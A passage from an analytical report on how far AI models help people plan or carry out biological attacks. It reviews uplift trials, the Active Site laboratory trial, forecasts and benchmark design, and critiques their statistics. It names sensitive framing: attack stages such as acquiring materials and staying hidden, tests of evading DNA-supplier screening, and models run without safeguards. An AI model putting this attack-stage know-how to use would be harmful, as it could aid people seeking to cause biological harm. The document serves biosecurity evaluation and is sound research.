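In earlier trials, people planned or researched an attack instead of answering questions with known answers. For *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024), the research organisation RAND had 15 teams write plans, which graders scored for viability. Vaccaro and colleagues calculate a U of 0.94, meaning teams with AI did slightly worse. In OpenAI's 2024 trial, 100 participants, half biology experts and half students, researched the steps of creating a biological threat. The U was 1.15. Neither result was statistically significant.

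Anthropic's 2025 trials of bioweapon planning gave higher figures. In the first, people with Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 2.1 times as high as people with only the internet. In a later trial, the ratio was 2.5 for Claude Opus 4, 1.7 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 1.5 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 2.1 in one trial and 1.5 in another, and only the first result was statistically significant. Small groups are one likely reason the results differed. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) reports that the groups had 8 to 10 people each and that the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. In groups that small, one unusually able participant can noticeably change the average, so differences of a few tenths between models in separate trials are weak evidence of a real difference.

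Anthropic treats its results as an update on a similar RAND experiment from 2023, which found no significant difference, and attributes the change to better models. Better models probably explain much of the rise from 0.94 to 2.5, but some of it may come from removing refusals, because Anthropic's participants used a version of Claude without safeguards, while RAND's teams used models that sometimes refused to help.

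When U is calculated from marks instead of success rates, it also depends on the rubric's zero point, which is arbitrary. If people without AI average 20 marks and people with AI average 50, U is 2.5. If the graders add 20 marks for steps that everyone gets right, the averages become 40 and 70 and U falls to 1.75, although nobody's plan has changed. A U of 2.5 on Anthropic's rubric is therefore not comparable with a U of 2.5 on an exam, although Vaccaro and colleagues recommend the ratio partly because it has no units, which they believe allows comparison across tasks and scoring systems.

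There is much less evidence about cyberattacks. Only one of the nine public evaluations that Vaccaro and colleagues list concerns cybersecurity. In it, Meta had 62 internal volunteers attempt a hacking challenge with and without AI, and found no significant gain.

### Trials with biologists in 2026

Some trials in 2026 tested whether AI helps people with doctorates. Anthropic's April safety document for Claude Mythos Preview describes one in which biologists without weapons experience had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for producing a difficult virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail.

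Six biologists had only the internet, ten had Claude Opus 4.6 and twelve had Mythos Preview without its safeguards. Those with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures and wrote significantly better protocols than the internet-only group. Those with Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6. In an earlier trial, biologists with the older Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6, so Opus 4.6 appeared to help less. Anthropic notes that conditions differed between the trials, including how many days participants could spread their hours over.

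Mythos Preview also attempted the task five times by itself and averaged 4.0 failures, slightly fewer than the biologists who used it. Biologists with doctorates therefore seem to have added little to the model's protocols, just as the novices added little to earlier models' exam answers.

In a second trial, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic biological scenario. Outside graders judged that no plan was both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed. Anthropic describes no comparison group, so the amount of improvement is the graders' opinion, not a measured difference. The graders also noticed that the model sometimes built on a participant's unworkable idea without challenging it, which would waste an attacker's time.

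Anthropic became less sure of its conclusions as its models improved. In June 2026, it judged that Claude Mythos 5 did not cross its capability threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the next version, agrees that this version is probably still below the threshold, but objects that the finding depends heavily on the subjective judgements of perhaps fewer than ten experts, only three of whom assessed chemical weapons. It also criticises Anthropic for not having outsiders check the finding.

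### Why a mark is not a probability of success

A plan that scores 76% does not necessarily have a 76% chance of working, because one mistake in an essential step may make the whole attack fail, even if the other steps earn high marks. Anthropic's 18 critical failures give a rough idea of how much a plan's score and its chance of working can differ.

As a simplification, suppose the 18 points are equally difficult and that getting one right makes no difference to the chance of getting another right. Biologists averaging 6.6 failures get 63% of the points right, and those averaging 4.3 get 76% right. Measured by marks, U is only 1.2. The chance of getting all 18 right in the better group is

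$$\left(1 - \frac{4.3}{18}\right)^{18} \approx 0.7\%$$

The same calculation for the other group gives about 0.03%, so the U for complete success is about 27. The marks greatly understate the relative improvement and greatly overstate the chance of success. Anthropic would consider a result below 1.8 failures notable. At 1.8 failures, the chance of complete success would be about 15%.

Someone who understands the subject tends to get many points right together, so real errors are not independent, and flawless protocols are more common than the simple model predicts. Nobody in the trial produced one, though, and the best protocol written with Mythos Preview still had two critical failures.

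Even with a flawless protocol, an attacker would still have to do the practical work, which Anthropic stresses is difficult even for experts. An attacker might find and fix some errors in a written protocol along the way, perhaps with the AI's help, but would also make new ones in the lab. Novices find it especially hard to recognise a bad answer. When participants in the study by Zhang and colleagues said they were 100% confident, those with AI were right only about 45% of the time, and those with only the web were right about 35% of the time.

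Ho and Berg concluded in 2025 that developers' tests were not strong evidence that AI could enable amateurs to make biological weapons. They still thought Anthropic was largely justified in activating stronger safeguards, because the tests made the danger plausible. The 2026 trials strengthen the case that AI improves what people can write down, but they do not measure what people can carry out. Ho and Berg called for physical trials to measure that, such as the one Hong and colleagues ran in 2025.

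## Does help on a screen become success in a laboratory?

In the only large laboratory trial so far, novices with AI completed a sequence of laboratory tasks about as often as novices with only the internet, though they seemed to get slightly further through each task. But the trial was too small to detect a modest benefit, and it used models from mid-2025. A later study of the participants' conversations found that the models often gave wrong advice, so newer models might help more.

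### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a nonprofit organisation that studies how AI affects biological work, ran the trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people with at most two weeks' hands-on experience of the main laboratory techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half had a background in biological subjects.

The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The AI group could use any of the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that block dangerous requests switched off. Firewalls blocked the internet-only group from every known AI tool, including the AI summaries in search engines. All participants had four hours of training in using language models before the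 assignment, so that both groups started with similar skills.

The five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring an amount of RNA. The middle three formed the core sequence, which models the essential steps in making a virus. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions. They had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and they could try as often as they liked.

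Participants knew which group they were in, but the people judging their work did not. Two coordinators collected the samples under code names and mixed the two groups' samples together before assessment. The researchers registered the main outcome in advance and wrote their analysis plan before learning who had used AI.

This blinding mattered because the researchers changed some rules. After the trial ended, they cut the virus yield that counted as success to a fifth of the original figure, to match what staff could achieve with the materials supplied. They did not yet know who was in which group, so they could not have picked the new figure to favour one group.

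### Nine people finished the core sequence

In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet-only group. The uplift ratio U is therefore 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. That interval is consistent with AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half. Two more successes in the AI group would have raised U to about 1.2.

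The table shows all five tasks. Some of the success rates are calculated from the differences and ratios that Hong and colleagues report.

| Task | Internet only | With AI | U | 95% interval for U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 77.6% | 81.8% | 1.05 | 0.89 to 1.25 |
| Growing human cells | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 | 0.97 to 1.62 |
| Assembling DNA | 18.4% | 15.6% | 0.85 | 0.42 to 1.69 |
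| Producing a harmless virus | 11.8% | 18.2% | 1.54 | 0.72 to 3.29 |
| Measuring RNA | 6.6% | 10.4% | 1.58 | 0.57 to 4.43 |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks but slightly worse on the whole sequence. This is possible because completing the sequence required the same person to succeed at every task in it. In the AI group, 14 people produced the virus and 12 assembled the DNA, but only 4 completed the sequence. In the internet-only group, 9 produced the virus, 14 assembled the DNA and 5 completed the sequence. With numbers this small, the overlap between the people who succeeded at each task could easily be luck.

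The overlap also shows that multiplying the success rates for the parts of a project can underestimate the chance of finishing the whole, in this case by a factor of three. If assembling DNA and producing the virus had been unrelated abilities, only about 2% of the internet-only group would have managed both. At least 6.6% did, probably because some people were better at laboratory work in general.

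The cell-growing task gave the clearest sign that AI helped. The difference in success rates between people with and without AI narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.059). It was significant (P = 0.025) among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, of whom 79.7% succeeded with AI and 62.5% without. But that comparison leaves out people who dropped out, so random assignment no longer fully protects it from bias. The researchers also tested four tasks as secondary outcomes without correcting for the number of tests. If AI had no effect, four independent tests would still produce at least one false alarm about 19% of the time.

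### What could the trial have detected?

The researchers had expected the sequence to be much easier. Based on pilot work, they assumed that 18.8% of people would finish it with the internet alone and 40.4% with AI. At those rates, a trial with about 75 people in each group would have had a 90% chance of detecting the difference. The actual success rate without AI was about a third of what they had assumed.

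At that lower rate, detecting even a doubling takes many more people. The calculation below gives the number needed in each group to detect a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%, with a one-sided 5% test and an 80% chance of success:

$$n \approx \frac{(1.645 + 0.842)^2 \times (0.066 \times 0.934 + 0.132 \times 0.868)}{(0.132 - 0.066)^2} \approx 250$$

The first bracket reflects the chosen error rates, the second reflects chance variation in the two groups, and the denominator is the square of the difference to be detected. By this formula, the trial needed 250 people per group, and it had less than a third of that. Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, wrote in a post for METR that it cost $1.9 million. At the same cost per person, a trial with 500 participants would cost about $6 million, though Righetti says most of the costs are fixed.

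Hong and colleagues estimate that their trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. So even if AI had tripled the odds, raising the share of novices who finished from 6.6% to about 17%, the trial would have missed the effect roughly a quarter of the time.

The trial is much better evidence against large effects. Vaccaro and colleagues gave a U of 5 as an example of the smallest effect that would matter, which is well above the trial's upper limit of 2.62. The trial would pass the equivalence test described earlier if researchers set the largest harmless effect at 5, but fail if they set it at 2. The interval for the difference in success rates runs from a loss of 9.9 percentage points to a gain of 6.9, so it excludes the gain of 21.6 points that the researchers had planned for. But a gain of 6.9 points would still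 mean 69 extra successes for every 1,000 people who tried.

The AI group's success rate is less uncertain than the ratio, with a 95% interval of about 2% to 13%. We can therefore be fairly confident that most novices like these would not have finished the sequence within eight weeks using mid-2025 models, even though we can't tell whether AI made success more or less likely.

### Signs of a smaller benefit

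To get more information from so few successes, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model after seeing the results. They assumed that the effects of AI on different tasks are related, and that some participants are more able than others. For a typical task of this kind, the estimated U is 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (The upper limit is the same as in the main result by coincidence.) Under this model, the probability that AI helps at all is 85.5%.

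For the core sequence, the statistical model estimates a U of 1.32, although the observed figure was 0.79. The estimate is higher because it also uses results from the tasks where the AI group did better. That is reasonable only if AI's help with one task is a good guide to its help with another. Participants' conversations with AI give some reason to doubt this, since it gave usable instructions for growing cells but often failed at planning the DNA assembly.

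The researchers also divided four of the tasks into steps and recorded how far each person got. At 21 of 22 steps, a larger share of the AI group had succeeded. This is weaker evidence than it may seem because the steps are not independent. Anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has already passed the first four, so an early lead also shows up at later steps. Using a separate model for each task, the researchers estimated the probability that AI helped people get further at between 81% and 96%.

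AI users also grew cells successfully about six days sooner on average, and those who succeeded typically needed three attempts instead of four. On the DNA task, they submitted their first request for materials sooner but were no faster to request the correct ones, so some of their apparent progress was only an earlier request for the wrong materials.

Hong and colleagues argue that partial progress matters because people who reach later steps may be more likely to finish eventually. That seems plausible for someone with a year to work, but an eight-week trial can't confirm it. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a plain-language summary of the trial, claims "some confidence there was not a large effect" and signs of a modest one, which is about as much as the data support.

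### What forecasters expected

Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict them. Parry, Williams and colleagues report the predictions in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The table shows median predictions for the share of participants who would complete the core sequence. The last column is the ratio of the two medians.

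| | Internet only | With AI | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

Chance does not explain why the median forecast was so far off. If 27% of novices could finish with AI, the probability of four or fewer successes among 77 people would be about one in a million. If 16% could, as the superforecasters predicted, the probability would be about 0.4%.

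The virologists' forecasts were furthest from the actual success rates, mainly because they overestimated how well novices would do with or without AI. But they expected a smaller relative gain from AI than the superforecasters did. There were only 17 virologists, and the differences between the groups of forecasters were not statistically significant.

The forecasters also estimated the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or cause $1 trillion of damage. Of the 65 who answered again after learning the results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. A large change would have been surprising, because such outbreaks include laboratory accidents and attacks by trained scientists, and a trial with novices provides no evidence about either.

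Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to imagine a repeat of the trial with a larger uplift, in which 25% of novices finished with AI and 5% without. This fivefold uplift would roughly double the forecasters' estimate of the outbreak risk, to a median of 0.7%. But they did not expect such a result soon. Their median forecast for the AI group's success rate was 7% if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% in 2030.

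### Why did AI help so little?

Zhang and colleagues report that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than those without, in an on-screen study that used models of about the same age. That figure appears to be the odds ratio discussed earlier, which corresponds to a U of about 3.4, compared with an estimated 1.4 for a typical laboratory task. The difference is large enough to need an explanation. Chan and colleagues suggest that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. The two studies also differed in other ways. For example, answering a question takes hours, while a laboratory task can take weeks.

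A popular explanation is tacit knowledge, the know-how that people get from doing or watching and can't easily learn from text. The trial provides some evidence for it. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that is difficult to describe.

Tacit knowledge does not explain the results for individual tasks very well. Growing cells depends on sterile technique and on judging by eye whether the cells are healthy, yet more than half of the internet-only group managed it, and AI seems to have helped. The AI group did slightly worse than the internet-only group at assembling DNA, even though people first had to analyse sequences and choose the right fragments, which is the kind of on-screen problem AI should be good at.

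Hong and colleagues found that the models frequently generated incorrect sequences and recommended unsuitable reagents. In November, Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues (2026) published *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a SecureBio and RAND analysis of participants' transcripts. They also found frequent incorrect advice, including the wrong DNA fragments and the wrong assembly method, and concluded that tacit knowledge was not the only barrier.

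This finding affects how long the trial's result will stay relevant. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models give more accurate advice, including the correct fragments and method. If wrong advice was a major obstacle, repeating the trial with these models could produce quite a different result, and the forecast of 7% for 2026 may be too low. Better advice would change less if the main obstacle was a lack of hands-on skill. Because the accuracy of advice is measured on screen, only another laboratory trial could settle the question.

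Many participants may also have failed to get the help the models could have given. Experts usually write benchmark questions in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask. Participants' use of the models over the trial ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (short pieces of text). About 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model find a problem. The true share could be lower, because the researchers had no records of images sent to Claude.

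Hong and colleagues found no clear link between heavier use of AI and success at growing cells. They take this as evidence against a simple relationship between the two, but their estimate is very uncertain and ranges from a moderate negative link to a strong positive one. People who struggled may also have asked the AI more questions, which would hide any benefit. Between weeks 2 and 8, AI users became less convinced that AI was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

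Lack of time probably explains the low success rates better than it explains the small difference between the groups. The RNA task, for example, did not open until session 23 of 39. A longer trial would have produced more successes and therefore a more precise answer, but not necessarily a higher U. AI users grew cells about six days sooner, so extra weeks might mainly have let the other group catch up.

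Wrong advice seems the best-supported explanation for the results of the DNA task, which few people in either group completed. Hands-on skill must also have mattered, because novices in both groups struggled to produce the virus. It is far less clear how much it would have helped to use the same models more effectively.

### Novices, students and real attackers

The trial was more realistic than any written test, but it still used a stand-in task. The virus was harmless, and participants had a fully equipped laboratory with materials in stock. They also did not have to combine the tasks into one project, and some tasks were simpler than their real equivalents.

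Other conditions made success harder than it might be for an attacker. Participants had to stop after eight weeks, could not study between sessions and could not ask anyone for help. A determined group could take longer, hire people with relevant skills and use software built around the models. Hong and colleagues therefore warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. Righetti thinks it is still unknown whether such trials overestimate or underestimate the real effect of AI.

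Most of these conditions would change the success rate, but not necessarily U. If half of all would-be attackers fail to obtain materials, whether or not they have AI, both success rates halve and U stays the same. If AI also helps people obtain materials, U would be higher in the real world than in a trial that supplied the materials.

The choice of participants may matter even more. People with some training could ask better questions and recognise more errors in the answers, so AI might help them more than it helped these novices. But they also have less to learn, which could reduce the benefit. The trial doesn't show which effect is larger. Prior experience made no detectable difference to how much AI helped its participants, but almost all of them were beginners.

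### Problems reported by researchers who run these studies

Many of these difficulties are common to uplift studies. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners in July and August 2025 about studies in biology, cybersecurity, education and other fields. The group was small and made up mostly of academics and independent researchers in the United States, with only one person from an AI company. Two of the Active Site trial's authors also worked on the interview study.

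The table lists the nine problems practitioners described, with an example of how each affected the Active Site trial or was handled in it.

| Problem | In the Active Site trial |
|---|---|
| A study covers only some routes to harm | It tested novices on one kind of virus-making workflow |
| The right comparison group is unclear | The comparison group had no AI at all, which is becoming unusual |
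| Researchers can't recruit the people they care about | Mostly students stood in for attackers |
| Skill with AI varies between people and grows over time | Everyone had four hours of training, but use still varied widely |
| Models change during a study | GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 became available in the last weeks |
| People without AI use it secretly, or learn from those who have it | Four of the 76 admitted occasional use, and the groups worked in separate rooms |
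| People's expectations of AI affect how they perform | Participants knew their group, but assessors did not |
| Secrecy and commercial interests limit publication | The researchers published their methods, analysis plan and code |
| Results are hard to apply to later models and users | Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running |

Excluding the four people who admitted to using AI did not change the trial's conclusions. Models can also change during a study, a problem more specific to AI. One interviewee noticed that a model had started refusing more requests after an unannounced update, so people who joined a study at different times might in effect be using different tools. Practitioners suggest that developers guarantee access to a fixed version for as long as a study lasts.

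People can also misinterpret a study's results. One practitioner warned that finding no uplift on one route to harm does not rule out uplift on untested routes. The same person complained that people confuse how well users do a task with AI today with how well they would do it with a newly released model after several years of practice. Most studies measure the first, but a decision to release a model often depends on the second. The difference matters most when a developer publishes a model's weights, because it can't later withdraw the model from people who have copied it.

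Another problem is that the comparison group's tools keep improving. If every trial compares a new model with the one before it, researchers might find a U of 1.3 each time and conclude that the increase was modest. But after five such releases, people would succeed about 3.7 times as often as at the start. To detect this, researchers would need to keep one comparison fixed, for example by always including a group without AI, even as such a group becomes less realistic.

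### Laboratory evidence since the trial

By late 2026, no one appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models or with trained scientists. In a September 2026 review, Chan and colleagues still used the Active Site result as their randomised evidence on novices' laboratory work. The lack of trials with trained scientists is a serious gap because these scientists are closer to being able to make a weapon and might need less help. Righetti explains that such trials are harder to run because expert teams are difficult to recruit, success is harder to define when the research is new, and work that could be misused needs closer supervision.

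Some newer evidence does not depend on a novice doing the laboratory work. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that combine biology with software, includes a physical test in which OpenAI's o4-mini wrote a protocol and ran it on a laboratory robot, which assembled DNA. In the Active Site trial, the AI group also had access to o4-mini but did no better than the other group at assembling DNA.

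The robot test had no comparison group, so it shows that a model can direct this kind of work, but not how often it would succeed or how much it would help a novice. The test also suggests that the trial's result depends partly on the equipment. Participants in the trial needed skill to carry out a model's advice by hand, and robots could do some of that work. A novice would still need access to a robot and a way to recognise when the model's plan was wrong.

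## How can one check that a harmless task stands for a dangerous one?

Evaluators can justify using a harmless task in place of a dangerous one by comparing the content of the two, or by showing that results on the harmless task predict results on other tasks. Several teams have compared content carefully, but checks of prediction are much rarer. Those checks matter more to policymakers, because a test can resemble an attack in many ways and still reveal little about who could carry one out.

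Both checks concern construct validity. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) warns against treating benchmark results as the abilities themselves. A score can mislead if the test leaves out part of the ability or if the score depends on something else. For example, a written exam on lockpicking leaves out the feel of the pins, and if its questions are long and convoluted, the score also depends on reading skill.

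### What a test can leave out

Someone planning a biological attack would have to obtain materials, work with them by hand, hide the project, keep it going for months and recover from failures. Any safe test leaves out at least some of this.

As with the materials the Active Site trial supplied, leaving out part of the real task distorts U mainly when AI changes how well people handle that part. For example, a trial in which participants work openly would understate U if AI also helped attackers avoid attention, and would overstate it if attackers stayed away from commercial AI services for fear that the company would report them.

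The chance to fail and try again can matter enormously. Suppose a project has 40 steps, and a person with AI gets each one right 95% of the time. If a single error ends the project, the chance of finishing is

$$0.95^{40} \approx 13\%$$

If the person notices every error and can repeat each failed step once, the chance is

$$(1 - 0.05^2)^{40} \approx 90\%$$

People who can spot their own mistakes would score far too low on a test that marks only first attempts. If the evaluators pointed out the errors, people who can't spot their own would score too high.

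Developers can at least state what a test omits, so that readers can judge whether the gap matters. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting evaluations, offers sample wording. The sample describes the attackers of concern as a small group with at most an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000. It names specialised laboratory technique as their main barrier and identifies the benchmark relevant to it. It also states that the benchmark does not specifically include pathogens that people have used as weapons.

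### The Virology Capabilities Test

Each question in the Virology Capabilities Test describes a practical problem in a virology experiment, often with a photograph, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 virologists contributed more than 500 questions from their own laboratory work, and other experts reviewed them without knowing who had written them. SecureBio then dropped questions that non-experts could answer by searching the web. The version it described had 322 questions, 221 of them with an image.

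Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions chosen to match their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test and beat 94% of the experts on their matched questions. SecureBio was surprised by how badly the experts did. Its explanation is that the answer key records what a few virologists agreed on, and that individual specialists are worse than models at finding this consensus.

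If that is right, the score partly measures agreement with expert opinion. Expert opinion is usually a good guide to what works, but only an experiment can show whether the advice would have fixed the problem. SecureBio also found a few questions on which models' answers consistently differed from the answer key. On those questions, an answer marked wrong might be either worse or better than the experts' answer.

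A bigger gap is that each question gives the model a problem that an expert has already noticed and described, while a novice would first have to notice it. SecureBio replies that tutorials and AI models can bring people to the point where they get stuck, and that the test covers the problems virologists would expect them to be unable to solve without experienced help.

The Active Site trial gives some reason to doubt this reply. Most of its novices failed to assemble DNA, a task in general molecular biology, which SecureBio excluded from the test along with general cell biology. A high score on the test is therefore better evidence that a model could help someone who already works in virology than that it could help a beginner.

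SecureBio also left out a small amount of virology that it considered too hazardous, and it stresses that the test "does not measure hazardousness per se". The test covers standard techniques that researchers use every day. Anyone who infers danger from the score has to assume that a model that can troubleshoot these techniques can also troubleshoot the excluded ones. That seems likely for closely related methods, but the test can't confirm it.

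### ABC-Bench

SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* describes ABC-Bench as a test of what AI agents can do rather than what they know. These agents are language models that can use tools such as a programming environment and web search. The benchmark has three tasks: designing pieces of DNA that fit together, trying to get past the safety checks that DNA suppliers apply to orders, and writing code that makes a laboratory robot assemble DNA.

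*ABC-Bench* sets out seven principles for such tests:

1. They should measure abilities that could help someone cause serious biological harm, without creating new hazards.
2. They should test models as agents, with the tools that real users would give them.
3. Together, the tasks should cover a diverse range of abilities.
4. The tasks should correspond to steps on a path to harm.
5. Scoring should be objective and repeatable, preferably by computer.
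6. Evaluators should be able to run the tests quickly on new models.
7. The tests should include a precisely described human comparison group.

The fourth principle is the most useful for judging a stand-in, because designers must say which part of the attack each task represents. Results for the separate steps are meant to help estimate success on the whole path. But the Active Site results showed that multiplying success rates for parts of a project can badly underestimate how many people finish it. The three tasks also cover only some of the steps.

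Automatic scoring probably helped narrow the content, because a program can easily check code and DNA sequences. An agent can do most of the three tasks by writing code. *ABC-Bench* calls this the benchmark's most important limitation. It also complicates the comparison with people. The human experts had doctorates or equivalent industry experience and at least two years of Python programming, and they had up to five hours per task. They averaged 33% on DNA design, 22% on the supplier checks and 20% on the robot task. The best models scored 100% on DNA design and on the robot task.

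Some of the experts' errors were programming errors. A biologist would normally design DNA with dedicated software or by hand, so the test underrates people who are good at the biology but slow at coding. The benchmark also leaves refusals out of the models' average scores. Claude Opus 4.6 had a perfect score on DNA design even though it refused more than half of the attempts. Excluding refusals is reasonable for measuring capability, because an attacker might get around them, but the score then rests on fewer attempts and perhaps on easier ones.

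### The Biothreat Benchmark Generation framework

A test designer can also work out what an attacker would have to do before writing any questions. Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2025), in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models*, asked ten biosecurity experts what someone would have to do to carry out an attack with bacteria. The experts' answers ranged from deciding to pursue such a weapon to avoiding arrest. The researchers organised them into nine categories, 27 elements and 117 tasks.

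Seven experts and eight people with little or no technical background in biology then wrote questions that an attacker might ask about each task. The non-experts took part because a small extremist group would ask more basic questions than a state weapons programme. Together, the 15 writers produced 2,991 questions. The team removed those that were unclear, repetitive or easy to answer without AI, along with questions about terrorism in general, and kept 1,361.

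The category for producing the bacteria contains only 20 of the 117 tasks. Another 24 tasks concern acquiring the bacteria, equipment, staff and premises, and 13 concern secrecy. These counts show that a test of laboratory biology leaves out much of what an attack requires, though they don't measure how much of the danger lies in each category, because the tasks aren't equally difficult or important.

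Grouping questions by task is also more informative than giving only an overall score. Suppose a model answers 25 of 100 questions correctly. If those 25 answers are spread across many tasks in an attack, they may be useless, but if they cover everything someone needs for one essential task, the model could remove an obstacle.

The framework has gaps. For example, an attacker would need to know about covert communication, but the team removed questions about it because they apply to every kind of terrorism and would fit better in a general security benchmark. Ackerman and colleagues also point out that participants had to reason from past cases because, as far as the team knows, none of them had ever planned or carried out a biological attack. Their 2025 paper presents the structure without testing any models, so it can't show that the scores would predict anything better than an ordinary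 exam does.

The table compares how the three designs treat the parts of an attack that tests tend to omit.

| Part of an attack | Virology Capabilities Test | *ABC-Bench* | Biothreat framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obtaining materials | Not covered | DNA design and supplier checks only | Questions about it |
| Hands-on skill | Advice on laboratory problems | A robot replaces it | Questions about it |
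| Secrecy | Not covered | Supplier checks only | Questions about it |
| Duration | One question at a time | One task, with up to five hours for people | One question at a time |
| Failure and retry | The question describes the failure | The agent can test and correct its work | Separate questions |

The biothreat framework has the widest coverage, but it only has models answer questions. *ABC-Bench* has them carry out tasks, though it covers little. Neither involves a person using the model, so they can measure capability but not uplift. The framework's planned check for uplift is to keep only prompts that can't easily be answered with ordinary search tools. This is a sensible filter, but it can't replace a trial with people.

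### Specific tests are hard to check from outside

Designers have to keep more of a test secret the closer it comes to the target task. Ackerman and colleagues share the ordered list of 117 tasks only with vetted users because it could be used as a blueprint for an attack. They also withhold the details of four of the nine categories from the public. *ABC-Bench* omits the instructions for its most sensitive task.

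These decisions are sound, but they leave readers unable to check the parts that matter most. Outsiders can notice if a public question has the wrong answer, gives the answer away in its wording, or tests something no attacker would need to know. With a secret test, they have to trust the designers on all of this. Anyone can inspect a public test, but its makers have already removed the material closest to an attack, and its questions are more likely to end up in models' training data.

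Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that national AI safety institutes keep secure registries, which would allow some scrutiny without publication. Researchers would file a study's design before collecting data, and independent reviewers with access would check the methods. The reviewers could also check whether the content matches the threat, which outsiders currently have to take on trust. This would help most if the reviewers included both people who doubt the threat and people who worry about it, because they are likely to notice different faults.

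People outside the AI industry should also judge the tests that the industry helps to fund. Frontier Model Forum's *Grant-Making to Address AI-Bio Risk Challenges* reports that the Forum, an industry body, supported the development of the Virology Capabilities Test. There is no sign that this support made the test lenient, and its results have given developers little reassurance.

### Describing tasks by numbers

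To show that a stand-in predicts anything, evaluators need results on two tasks, so that they can check whether results on one predict results on the other. Even a perfect review of content can't establish this. Vaccaro and colleagues outline a five-step procedure for making this check, which they present as an example to refine.

1. **Describe each task by 18 numbers.** Four concern the thinking involved, such as complexity and time horizon. Six concern knowledge, such as chemistry and programming, and four concern resources, such as tools and materials. The last four concern risk, such as how easy the activity is to detect.
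2. **Calculate how similar the stand-in and the target are.** Weights make some of the 18 features count for more than others.
3. **Measure U on both tasks.** Researchers repeat this for many pairs of stand-ins and targets.
4. **Calculate the correlation between the two sets of U values.** A stand-in is useful if targets with high uplift tend to have stand-ins with high uplift.
5. **Estimate how similarity affects validity.** A fitted curve gives the probability that a stand-in with a given similarity is valid. Researchers can then apply the curve to new pairs.

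If $p_k$ and $t_k$ are the numbers for feature $k$ of the stand-in and the target, and $w_k$ is its weight, the similarity is

$$S = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, p_k\, t_k}{\left|\sum_k w_k\, p_k\right| \left|\sum_k w_k\, t_k\right|}$$

In the worked example, the stand-in is designing a protocol to make a harmless protein, and the target is planning how to acquire biological materials that someone could misuse. Vaccaro and colleagues report a similarity of 0.78. Their curve then gives the probability that the stand-in is valid:

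$$P(\text{valid}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-0.75 - 1.59 \times 0.78}} \approx 0.88$$

Vaccaro and colleagues make clear that the 0.75 and the 1.59 are assumed values. With these values, even a stand-in with a similarity of zero would have a 68% chance of being valid. The 88% therefore comes mostly from the assumption that stand-ins usually work, which the procedure is supposed to test.

A more basic fault in the similarity formula is that S depends on the arbitrary scale of the weights. Each weight appears once in the numerator but twice in the denominator, so doubling all the weights halves S, even though the relative importance of the features has not changed. For the two tasks in the example, S is 0.06 if every weight is 1, and 1.08 if every weight is 1/18, so that they add up to 1. The same pair of tasks would have a 70% chance of being valid in the first case and a 92% chance in the second.

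Cosine similarity, a standard alternative, avoids this problem. It uses square roots in the denominator, so that the scale of the weights cancels out:

$$S_{\cos} = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, p_k\, t_k}{\sqrt{\sum_k w_k\, p_k^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_k w_k\, t_k^2}}$$

With equal weights, it gives 0.90 for the example. That is less high than it sounds, because two lists of 18 random numbers between 0 and 1 would score about 0.75 on average. Within that total, the two tasks score 0.99 on thinking, knowledge and resources, but only 0.65 on risk. A harmless stand-in has to differ from its target on risk, so perhaps those four features should be left out when judging whether uplift carries over.

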